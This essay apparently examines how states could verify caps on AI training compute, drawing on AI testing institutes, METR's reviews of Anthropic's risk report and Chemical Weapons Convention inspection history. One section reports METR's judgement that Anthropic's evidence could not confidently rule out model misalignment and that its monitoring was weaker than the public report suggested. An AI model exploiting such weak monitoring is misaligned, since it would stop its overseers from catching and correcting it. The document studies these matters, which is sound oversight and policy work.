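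Suppose a state trains two models with 70 billion parameters each, one on 5 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. By the usual formula, the first takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second 6.3 × 10²⁴, so only the second would break a cap of 4 × 10²⁴. Both models have the same number of weights and take up the same disk space. The second would probably score higher on most tests, but a tester could not infer the number of tokens from the score, since better data or training on a stronger model's answers would also raise the score.

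A test also covers only the model the operator submits. An operator could train a second model on the same cluster, keep it on a disk and pass every test with the first.

Even a perfect account of a cluster's chip time would not show whether the resulting model could help someone make a weapon. AISI is good at testing for that kind of capability. An agreement that limited both compute and capability would need inspectors who can account for chip time as well as inspectors who can test models.

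AISI's founding paper listed methods to "verify compliance with the UK's or other countries' regulatory frameworks for AI" among the tools the institute might develop. The institute does not seem to have made this a programme. In August 2026, Milton urged it to start a verification team, modelled on its existing red-teaming and alignment teams, and to run joint experiments with developers and other governments. That autumn, the institute listed eight vacancies in areas such as hacking, chemical and biological risks, human influence and alignment, but none for verifying agreements. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still proposing verification as a possible research agenda, alongside ways of identifying and tracing AI agents.

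The European Union's AI Office, which represents the EU in the network, comes closer to such a mandate. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Office of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about one and a half times the compute used to train Apertus. The Office can demand documents, including figures for training compute, and can evaluate a model with the help of outside experts. But the Act regulates companies that sell in the European market and does not set up inspections of another government's data centres. Someone would also still have to check the compute figures that developers declare.

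AISI could acquire some of the missing expertise without Britain training a national model. It can use public computers including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 GH200 chips, the same type that trained Apertus. If the Swiss team supplied full checkpoints and its old software, AISI could rerun parts of the Apertus training at the original scale and measure how far the results differed. Repeating 2% of the run on 4,096 chips would take a little over a day at full speed. Getting the old software to work would surely take much longer, and would probably teach AISI's staff more than the rerun itself.

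### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, shows how much a skilled outsider depends on access. Its staff know the subject well, though they have no national model to draw on. In 2026, METR reviewed two sections of the same Anthropic risk report, with very different access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence. The reviewers call their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text, but it made no cuts and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

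Anthropic had concluded in its risk report that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

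The reviewers changed their view on one point after reading the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not have worked this out from the public report, however much they knew about monitoring.

Another METR team had much more access. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the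 reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Better access made it possible for METR to estimate the rate of improvement, because much of the evidence was private. It does not fully explain why the second review went further than the first, since the two covered different risks.

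That evidence stayed private. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Redactions had mattered less in a pilot that METR ran with four companies early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

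As part of its work at Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. This bears directly on treaty verification because, of METR's planned work there, it came closest to showing how a cluster had been used. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had people on site and some data on training compute, but it had no right to finish the check.

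In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and it gave up any veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Before that announcement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that it shared an office with employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. The last objection matters most for a treaty, because inspectors would need a right of access that the operator could not cancel when a check became inconvenient. Hiring engineers or training a model would not give them that right.

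### Why the institutes cannot settle the question

Britain's institute is the largest, although the country has no frontier model of its own. This does not establish that national models make no difference, because Britain differs from South Korea and Singapore in other ways that could easily matter more. It spends heavily on its institute. The institute works in English, which makes it easier to recruit from American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so researchers can join the government without relocating.

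Suppose someone scored the five institutes in the table for expertise and tried to explain the scores with the simplest possible equation:

expertise = a + b₁ × budget + b₂ × language + b₃ × nearby companies + b₄ × national model

The equation has five unknown numbers and only five institutes to estimate them from. It would normally fit perfectly even if the scores were random, so its estimate of b₄ would be meaningless. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Eleven institutes would be better than five, but rich countries with AI companies nearby also tend to have larger institutes, and eleven cases are too few to separate those influences.

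There is also no measure of how well these institutes would verify an agreement. None of them has had to catch a government hiding a training run, and skill at testing models may be a poor guide to how well they would do that.

The careers of individual staff would be better evidence than the institutes' overall size. South Korea is a good test case because its institute opened before its model project began. If engineers from the project joined the institute and did work that its earlier staff could not, that would suggest national model building supplies expertise to the state. If they mostly moved to other companies, the knowledge would have stopped at the third link in the chain.

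## How the chemical industry shaped the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a longer record than the AI testing institutes. The treaty, in force since 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that states destroy their old weapons and that ordinary chemical plants don't make new ones. Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva wrote the rules for both kinds of inspection, and most of them had no experience running a chemical plant.

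The second job was awkward because people can misuse some very common chemicals as weapons, either directly or after further processing, as ICCA's *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* explains on behalf of the world's chemical associations. Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, the talks stalled in the 1980s partly over how to separate chemicals relevant to weapons from those in legitimate use, and partly over how to make verification workable.

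### What plant engineers knew

An early attempt to bring in outside expertise concerned phosphorus, which nerve agents such as sarin contain. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recounts that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted a working party of Eastern and Western experts on "phosphorus accountancy" from 1970 to 1972. They studied whether a verifier could use it to confirm that a country was not making nerve agents. The basic sum is simple:

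unexplained phosphorus = phosphorus bought − phosphorus in products and waste − increase in stocks

Each tonne of sarin contains about 0.22 tonnes of phosphorus. Suppose a country processes a million tonnes of phosphorus a year, mostly into fertiliser, and its records are accurate to 1%. The margin of error is 10,000 tonnes, enough to make about 45,000 tonnes of sarin. That is close to the entire chemical weapons stockpile the Soviet Union declared in 1987, which was no more than 50,000 tonnes. At a single plant handling 1,000 tonnes of phosphorus, a 1% error would be enough to make about 45 tonnes of sarin.

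The sum is therefore more useful for one plant than for a whole country. Even for one plant, someone has to know how accurate the records are and how much phosphorus normally ends up in the waste. Engineers who run such plants know this from their work, much as the Apertus engineers knew where their chip time had gone.

Negotiators also visited chemical plants. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, had been running workshops on chemical weapons since 1974. Trapp lists visits to plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere during the 1980s. Pugwash let negotiators and experts discuss problems that were not yet ready for formal talks. In 1991 it produced a study with SIPRI on verifying the uses of thiodiglycol. Trapp credits the study with clarifying many technical questions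 about inspecting industry.

### Regular meetings and the Canberra conference

The companies became involved rather late. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, dates the American industry's formal support to 12 October 1987, when the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) endorsed the planned treaty. The CMA's members made about 90% of American chemicals. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. Most of the associations offered advice on protecting confidential information, writing the rules for inspections, reporting data and setting up the inspectorate.

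That list roughly shows what the diplomats lacked. They could decide among themselves whether a state could refuse an inspection, but they needed help working out which figures a plant could report without much extra work. From 1987, industry representatives met negotiators in Geneva several times. In June 1989, industry associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Europe and Japan spent five days there meeting with each other and with delegations. Companies also helped their own governments rehearse inspections.

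The largest meeting took place in Canberra from 18 to 22 September 1989. The United States and Australia originally planned a conference on controlling the trade in weapons ingredients. Many developing countries saw export controls as a way to deny them technology, so the organisers changed the theme to support for the treaty. Bernauer counts 66 states at the conference, along with many industry representatives. They discussed inspection procedures, commercial secrets, the structure of the new organisation and the destruction of old stockpiles.

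The companies issued a joint statement supporting a global ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* describes it as a pledge by representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers, who had previously disagreed about inspections. The Australian industry's chief delegate said that the global industry had never made a joint statement before. The CMA also announced a voluntary scheme under which 175 American firms would report suspicious orders to the government.

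The Canberra conference probably did more for the treaty's politics than for its technical design. The more detailed advice came through the Geneva meetings. At the one on 24–27 June 1991, the main industry associations gave delegations a joint paper on how to verify that civilian plants were not making weapons. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) calls the practice of regular meetings "highly useful". Within a year of the June paper, the chairman of the negotiations had a draft treaty with a full set of rules for industry.

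### Schedules and thresholds

The treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how closely they relate to weapons and how much ordinary industry uses them. It exempts quantities below set thresholds. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) sets out the system. Senator Joseph Biden gave estimates of its effect on American industry at an April 1997 hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

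| Category | Chemicals covered | Who must report | US facilities, as estimated in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Direct ingredients with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 tonne | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Indirect ingredients with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tonnes | About 100 |
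| Other organic chemicals | Nearly everything else the industry synthesises | Producers above 200 tonnes, or above 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

The last row has a lower threshold because nerve agents contain phosphorus, sarin also contains fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that already handles those elements could switch to making weapons more easily than most.

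Setting thresholds like these requires both military and industrial knowledge. Military experts can say how much agent would matter in a war. In the 1980s France proposed letting each state keep a limited but militarily significant reserve of 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. To make 1,000 tonnes in a year at plants that each stayed below 30 tonnes, a state would need 34 plants. Over ten years it would need only four, so the threshold hinders a rapid build-up more than a slow one. Industry's role was to say how many legitimate plants each possible threshold would cover, which determined whether inspectors would have 100 sites to deal with or 10,000.

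Industry's role in choosing the actual numbers is harder to establish. Biden told the committee that the thresholds and exemptions resulted from the industry's help, but he was trying to persuade senators who feared for American business. The Conference on Disarmament's note credits diplomats, including Morris of Australia and Hyltenius of Sweden, as well as many private consultations and a paper by twelve delegations. Companies probably supplied much of the information while governments bargained over the figures.

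The draft's wording also affected what inspectors could see. It uses "plant site" for declarations and the smaller unit "plant" for inspections, so a company declares the whole site but inspectors concentrate on the relevant part of it. The chairman said that this met industry's concerns about undue interference, and that the distinction, though it seemed technical, had caused some of the most intractable arguments in the talks. Sweden had wanted to treat the whole site as the facility, which Greco thought would make inspections more effective but trade secrets harder to protect.

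### Facility agreements

A facility agreement sets out in advance how inspectors will work at a particular site. It can specify which areas they enter, which records they read and how they handle what they learn. The chemical industry strongly supported these agreements because they let companies identify the confidential information at each plant before inspectors arrived.

Greco objected to the work required to study each plant and negotiate a separate agreement for it. If each agreement took ten working days, covering the roughly 2,000 American sites within the treaty's scope would take about 90 person-years. Sweden proposed abandoning the agreements and inspecting a wider range of plants. It pointed out that the inspectorate would then not need to store detailed information about each facility, which would remove one way for secrets to leak.

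The final treaty is a compromise. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals normally get an agreement, but plants in the two lower categories get one only if their government asks. Agreements for the roughly 35 American Schedule 2 sites would take one person about a year and a half, again assuming ten days each. Industry kept the provision it wanted for the plants that would face the closest inspection, and the inspectorate avoided most of the work.

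### Trade secrets

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, told the 1997 hearing that an inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the pressure, temperature, ingredients, catalysts, reaction time and purification method. Dixie made small batches of specialised chemicals by methods it had developed itself, and those methods were the core of its business. Such disclosure would hardly matter for a bulk chemical such as ethylene, because competitors can license the process or read about it.

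Johnson's testimony suggests that a small plant can have more to lose from an inspection than a large one. A negotiator without industry experience might easily assume the opposite.

The treaty protects such information in an annex on confidentiality, which France proposed in 1989. Under the draft Greco examined, inspectors could collect only what they needed, and staff had to sign secrecy agreements. An accompanying proposal sorted information into four classes, from material for public release to material that must never leave the plant. The last class suits the industry well because an inspector can check a temperature record on site without taking it away.

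However, the annex gave companies no formal standing. A government or the head of the inspectorate could declare information confidential, but a company had to persuade its government to do so. Greco doubted that the annex should mention companies at all and suggested instead that governments take companies' views into account where necessary.

### Where governments overruled the companies

Companies knew more about their plants than diplomats did, and they also had money at stake. When the CMA gave its endorsement in 1987, it warned that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. The warning was technically sound, but the association also used it to argue against expanding the planned inspections.

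The clearest disagreement concerned ad hoc inspections, extra visits meant to cover plants that routine inspections missed. West Germany and Britain wanted these visits to cover Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. CEFIC, the European industry federation, wanted inspectors to check only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect secrets. Since Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use, inspectors looking only for those would have had little reason to study a company's normal products and would have been less likely to notice a plant stockpiling ingredients for a weapon.

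Most Western governments rejected CEFIC's limit because they thought it would make inspections ineffective. The 1992 draft extended declarations to a large part of the organic chemical industry. In return, industry got high thresholds, limited access for inspectors and a three-year delay before inspections began at plants in the last category. The chairman acknowledged that the thresholds for inspecting Schedule 3 plants were near the high end of the figures under discussion.

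Governments could therefore use the companies' knowledge without accepting all their conclusions. Many industrial countries already had some experience of their own from monitoring chemical plants to protect health and the environment. Greco considered this useful preparation, although well short of what the treaty required.

### Why American companies helped

In the 1960s the American chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. By the 1990s it was refusing to make ingredients for new chemical weapons and helping to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would cost it money. Karen Winzoski's *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Nonproliferation Review, 2011) attributes the change largely to the industry's wish to repair its public image. Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and several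 later scandals had badly damaged its reputation. Winzoski argues that an industry may accept costly rules if they restore its reputation and so protect its long-term profits.

Bernauer explains the timing more simply. The talks sped up in 1986 and 1987, mainly because the Soviet Union began to accept intrusive inspections, and a treaty that had seemed remote suddenly became likely. Companies that expected inspections anyway had good reason to help write the rules. This fits the date of the CMA's endorsement better than the Agent Orange affair does, but it does not explain why the association supported the treaty rather than trying to stop it. The two explanations are complementary.

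Trade became another motive once the treaty existed. Members would have to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, so American exporters stood to lose customers if the Senate refused to ratify. This helps explain the intense lobbying of 1996 and 1997, but probably not the decision of 1987.

Opponents of the treaty suspected that large chemical companies supported it because regulation would hurt their smaller competitors. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told senators that large companies could cope with regulation much better than small ones, and that such rules helped keep smaller competitors out. Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms at the United States Business and Industrial Council, called this a key reason for the large companies' support. The evidence is mixed, however. According to *Industry strongly supports CWC,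 says treaty reasonable and effective*, a fact sheet in favour of the treaty, the association of synthetic organic chemical manufacturers also backed ratification, and its more than 260 members were typically small businesses.

The chemical companies' advice was most reliable where they had little to gain by exaggerating, such as on the layout of a reporting form. It deserved more suspicion on questions like how many plants to inspect.

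### The Senate debate of 1997

The treaty still faced opposition in Washington despite the CMA's support. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how some Republican Senate staff became so hostile in the summer of 1996 that they refused to meet the industry's lobbyists. At one meeting that July, staff working for the treaty's opponents lectured industry representatives for an hour on the damage the treaty would do to their businesses.

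Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. The companies that testified or wrote to the committee in April 1997 worried mainly about cost and espionage. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete one inspection, while Dixie guessed up to $50,000. The government expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial sites a year, which would cost the industry about $12 million even at Sterling's upper figure.

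Some of the objections came from companies that knew how to run a plant but misunderstood the treaty. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, feared that it would have to report chlorine, sulphur, ammonia and other everyday substances, at a cost of up to $500,000 a year. None of the substances it named is on the treaty's schedules, and Biden pointed out that refineries were exempt. The company conceded in its letter that it did not understand the treaty thoroughly. Wayne Spears, whose firm made plastic pipe fittings, had put off an expansion because he did not know what he would have to report. He probably had nothing to report, although another state could still in principle request a challenge inspection of his factory.

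Dixie's concern was more serious. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supported it with results from an American rehearsal, in which soil and water from outside a chemical plant revealed its product and some details of the process. She added that testing equipment kept traces of a sample even after thorough cleaning.

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. It attached 28 conditions, one of which barred inspectors from taking samples out of the United States. Krepon and colleagues think this condition set a damaging precedent for China, Russia and Iran to follow, and was unnecessary because the treaty already had ample protection for samples. They trace it to a concession that White House staff offered in advance, not to a Republican demand. The industry's experts had helped to negotiate the treaty's balance between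 secrecy and verification, and politicians with less technical knowledge then changed it in the industry's name.

### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The main American associations for drug makers and biotechnology companies also supported ratifying the CWC, but the drug makers resisted a similar plan for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and in 1995 states began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The drug makers' association opposed routine visits to its members' plants. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. Industry resistance was therefore only one of several reasons the protocol failed, but negotiators lacked an ally like the CMA.

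The two treaties would have affected drug companies differently. The CWC exempted organic chemicals made by biological processes from routine reporting, so much of biotechnology escaped its main burden. The protocol would have sent visitors to the plants this exemption covered. Biological samples are also more sensitive than most chemical ones. A competitor who analyses a chemical still has to work out how to make it cheaply, but one who obtains a few living cells of a production strain can grow more.

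Thresholds are less useful in biology for a similar reason. A small culture can grow into a large one within days, so negotiators could not exempt small quantities and concentrate on the biggest producers.

A quantity threshold is practical for AI chips, as it was for bulk chemicals, but a finished model is as easy to copy as a bacterial strain. AI developers may therefore welcome inspectors who count chips but strongly resist any who could access the model weights.

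### How far a national model programme compares

For the CWC, the most useful knowledge for inspecting industry came largely from companies with civilian plants. Inspectors needed to know, for example, how much thiodiglycol an ink factory normally uses, and expertise in munitions would not have helped them with that. State weapons programmes contributed to a different part of the treaty, because only states that owned chemical weapons could explain from experience what the old munitions looked like and how to destroy them safely. In October 1987 the Soviet Union showed its standard chemical munitions and a mobile destruction unit to about 130 representatives of 51 states at Shikhany.

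A cap on training compute resembles the civilian half of the treaty because it covers activity that is legal up to a limit. The closest counterparts to the chemical companies are the large AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers. A national model programme is more like one more chemical plant. Its engineers can describe their own cluster in detail, as the Swiss engineers have done, but a negotiator needs figures from many operators to set a sensible threshold or a normal range of efficiency. CMA members together had hundreds of plants, with different processes and decades of records.

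A national AI programme is also not much like a state weapons programme. The AI equivalent of a weapons programme would be a secret project to build what the agreement forbids. Apertus was public and far smaller than a frontier training run, so its staff learned little about how to hide one.

Public ownership would not in itself be a handicap, because what mattered in the chemical industry was experience of running ordinary plants. East Germany's state-run chemical plants received Pugwash visitors, just as private plants in the West did.

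The comparison is weaker because the two industries have different interests. Chemical companies agreed to a ban on weapons that hardly any of them sold, and the treaty left their main business alone, whereas an agreement to limit frontier training would restrict the main business of the companies giving the advice. If a developer said that a lower compute cap was impossible to verify, negotiators would have even more reason for suspicion than they had with CEFIC. A national programme might help because its engineers could tell the government which claims were true and which were just self-serving. However, Western governments overruled CEFIC with the help of regulators and outside scientists, and a state could also hire former AI company engineers to assess developers' claims.

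Facility agreements should be easier to arrange for AI. Negotiating a separate one for each of 2,000 chemical sites was impractical, but far fewer clusters are large enough for a frontier training run. Each cluster could have its own agreement on where inspectors put their equipment and which records stay in the building. A verifier would need the operator's help to draft one, because a national model team in another country would not know the site's layout or where its secrets were.

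Once the CWC was in force, chemical companies also helped train future OPCW inspectors by opening their plants and training facilities to them. The trainees could learn how a working plant operates without their governments building one. AI developers could train inspectors in their data centres in the same way. If they refused, a national programme's cluster would be a reasonable place for the basic training instead, but inspectors would still not see a frontier cluster until they had to inspect one.

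## Trial inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention

From the mid-1980s, governments tested whether draft inspection rules would work by holding trial inspections, which were rehearsals at real sites before any rules were binding. Touring a chemical plant could show negotiators how it worked, but not whether a draft rule would work there. Trial inspections had become common by 1990. The Conference on Disarmament's (1990) published documents for that year's session include 17 reports of them from 12 countries, including East and West Germany, the Soviet Union, India, Egypt and Yugoslavia.

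The Government of Canada's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), which the University of Saskatchewan prepared under contract, examined what it would take to inspect stockpiles, destruction plants, weapons factories and civilian industry. The researchers found it hard to estimate the staff and money needed without trial inspections to go by. They left out challenge inspections, which are made at another state's request and at a site that state chooses.

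Three years later, Canada estimated that the new organisation would need about 600 inspectors, at least 1,000 staff in all and some $120 million a year, according to a chronology printed in the same issue as Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990). Routine visits to roughly a thousand more plants that could make chemical weapons might take another 200 inspectors. The trials probably helped Canada make this estimate, but so did having a fuller draft treaty.

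### How a trial worked

In June 1986, Australia issued an eight-page report on a trial inspection in its chemical industry, according to the catalogue of the Harvard Sussex Program, a research programme on chemical and biological weapons. Negotiators did not receive a working paper on how to run such trials until September 1988. West Germany followed that paper in a trial inspection in February 1989 at a plant making a Schedule 2 chemical (Conference on Disarmament, 1989). Australia submitted a second report, of 23 pages, that April (Australia, 1989).

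Egypt's trial, which it reported in January 1990, shows the procedure in detail:

1. The government chose a state-owned plant that made small batches of various chemicals. Egypt said that the plant was fully capable of producing chemical weapons of all kinds.
2. It picked an ordinary product, sodium toluene sulphonate, and treated it as if it were on the treaty's lists. The company declared how much it had made the year before.
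3. Inspectors spent half a day at the plant agreeing how to take samples and protect secrets, and hearing how the process worked.
4. They came back for a day and a half, watched the plant make a batch from start to finish, and compared what they saw with the company's records. They could read confidential records only on the premises.
5. A plant employee took samples from the reactor, tanks, raw materials, product and waste. The plant's own laboratory analysed them while the inspectors watched.
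6. The inspectors compared the materials going in with the product coming out, discussed their findings with the plant's managers for about an hour, and reported to Geneva.

The comparison left half a tonne of toluene unaccounted for. The team explained that the plant had lost 8.9% because the reaction never runs to completion, and another 1.1% while neutralising and moving the product. If those are shares of the toluene, the batch used about five tonnes. An inspector who expected a complete reaction might have accused the plant of diverting a tenth of its raw material.

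The exercise was a very weak test of whether inspectors could catch a cheat. Two of the five team members were managers at the company, including the head of production for the unit under inspection. A third came from the Ministry of Industry, which owned the company. The plant received only short notice, but its managers had already agreed that the inspection would coincide with the start of a batch.

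The trial was much better at exposing gaps in the draft rules. A company with several multi-purpose plants could move production from one to another, or make something else between visits. Egypt asked whether anything other than a later comparison of materials would reveal this. Egypt also found that inspectors could not confirm a declaration without seeing details of the process, which made a routine inspection more intrusive than the draft suggested. It also asked who would be liable if an inspector leaked a secret to a competitor.

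Egypt had put the technical expert from its treaty delegation on the team, so the person who discovered these problems could raise them in the negotiations without a separate office to pass the knowledge on. Doing the same for an AI agreement would be an inexpensive way to connect engineers with treaty staff.

### Records, residues and stages

Other states used their trials to test particular methods. Canada held its second trial at the Merck Frosst drug plant in Pointe-Claire, Quebec, which represented companies that use a Schedule 2 chemical as an ingredient. Inspectors have to check these companies differently from those that make such a chemical. The trial examined whether inspectors could follow the chemical through the company's paperwork, how many business secrets this would expose, and whether quality-control procedures could supply extra evidence.

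Drug makers already keep detailed batch records, so using those records would add less work than a new reporting system. Engineers who train AI models also keep logs for their own use. In both cases the operator writes the records, so a verifier would still need samples or replay to check them.

East Germany rehearsed a challenge inspection at an industrial plant. Its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) was one of three papers it submitted in mid-1990. Another covered the method, and the third proposed using "memory effects", the traces that equipment retains from earlier production. Greco describes the East German method as a series of increasingly intrusive stages, in which inspectors continue only if the results so far give them reason to. They might therefore be satisfied that a plant was innocent before they reached its most sensitive areas.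 The United States later tried this approach in two trials.

Inspectors of AI clusters could borrow the idea of stages but would find few memory effects. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off or the next job overwrites them. Inspectors may therefore find no trace of past work unless a log, a network tap or a power meter recorded it at the time.

France held its first practice challenge inspection on 6–7 June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it called "not particularly sensitive". It concluded that it needed more trials. Inspectors can look around an ordinary depot fairly freely, so a trial there is weak evidence of what would happen at a site with real secrets.

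### Bargaining over every room

Britain prepared for the harder case, in which another state could request an inspection anywhere, including at a nuclear weapons site, and Britain could not refuse under the draft treaty. In June 1989 William Waldegrave, a foreign office minister, told Parliament that the government was running a comprehensive programme of trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard, 1989). The programme aimed to find out whether Britain could prove its compliance while protecting its security, and to draw lessons for the negotiations in Geneva (Hansard, 1990). It therefore mainly prepared Britain to host inspections.

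Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, describes how hosts in the early exercises granted access only gradually. Inspectors had to argue their way into a building, and sometimes found it empty. They wondered why the hosts had argued so hard, became more suspicious and demanded to see more. The hosts were protecting secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but they behaved as if they were hiding a violation.

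The British used random selective access at a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts let the inspectors choose 20% of the storage bunkers to enter. Some of the chosen bunkers contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the sensitive features, and someone checked that the staff weren't carrying anything away.

At another site, where Britain designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, the hosts divided one very sensitive building into about 40 zones, not all of which followed the internal walls. Inspectors could choose up to 20% of the zones, and staff covered any sensitive object too small to hide anything relevant to the treaty. Although one inspector was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

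This arrangement suited the inspectors because they no longer had to win access to each room, and the hosts could not have known which rooms to clear. It also suited the hosts, who revealed only a fifth of the site.

### What a 20% sample can find

Cooper writes that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. The arithmetic does not support such a strong claim. Suppose inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random and always recognise a forbidden item if they enter its zone. If *k* zones contain such items, then:

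chance of finding at least one = 1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × …), with *k* fractions in the brackets

Each fraction is the chance of missing one more of the zones that matter, given that the inspectors have missed the others.

| Zones containing forbidden items | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

The inspectors would have to enter 38 of the 40 zones to have a 95% chance of finding something kept in a single zone. The British hosts divided a few very sensitive zones further and again let inspectors choose a percentage of the parts. If that percentage was also 20%, the inspectors would have only a 4% chance of finding an item kept in one of those parts.

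Random selective access therefore works best for finding a stockpile, because a militarily useful quantity of chemical weapons would probably fill several bunkers. It works much less well for finding a small laboratory. Even a 20% risk of detection might deter a government that feared being caught, but finding nothing would not prove that the site is clean.

A secret training run is closer to a stockpile. If a hidden run used 125 of the 1,250 servers in a 10,000-chip cluster, inspectors who examined 30 servers at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one used in the run. A stolen or forbidden model stored on one server is more like the small laboratory, and the same 30 checks would have a 2.4% chance of finding it.

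The British procedure would need one important change for use on a computing cluster, which is that the verifier would have to record what every server was doing before announcing which ones it had chosen, or disconnect the chosen servers from the network as it announced them. At the air force station, inspectors could wait outside a bunker because nobody could remove a bomb without passing them, but a cluster operator could stop a secret job, or move it to other servers, within seconds of hearing the choice. A computer security specialist would probably spot this problem immediately. A rehearsal would show whether the precaution worked and how badly it disrupted other users' jobs.

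### From the rehearsals to the treaty

Britain submitted the results of its trial inspections in July 1990 in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By late 1991 the draft treaty had rules for this kind of managed access. Greco cites four British trials of random selective access at military sites as evidence that inspectors could work effectively even where a state kept nuclear weapons.

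The final treaty, signed in January 1993, lists measures that a host may take during a challenge inspection. Much of this list matches what Cooper had described just over two years earlier.

| Practice in the British rehearsals | Measure in the final treaty |
|---|---|
| Inspectors choose up to 20% of bunkers or zones | Inspectors choose a given percentage or number of buildings, or of areas inside a sensitive building |
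| Staff cover sensitive displays and equipment | The same |
| Staff move sensitive papers from offices into safes | Staff remove sensitive papers from offices |
| Staff log off computers and turn off devices that show data | The same, in almost identical words |
| Hosts keep careful control of conversation | Not on the list |
| Not in Cooper's account | Inspectors may test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products |
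| Not in Cooper's account | In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors may enter certain areas |

The resemblance makes it very likely that the rehearsals shaped the text, although other countries' trials also informed the negotiations. West German and Dutch trials, for example, supported the use of instruments that could examine munitions without revealing military secrets. Cooper mentions X-rays, ultrasound and neutron analysis, and says that with such equipment, inspectors at the air force station could easily have shown that the weapons were not chemical.

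If a host restricts access, the treaty also requires it to make every reasonable effort to show that it is not using the hidden part for anything forbidden. This closely follows Cooper's advice. He thought a host should decide before any inspection which features it could never show, offer limited access at first, and widen it in steps up to that limit. He also thought the host should be helpful from the start, partly because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and so learn less.

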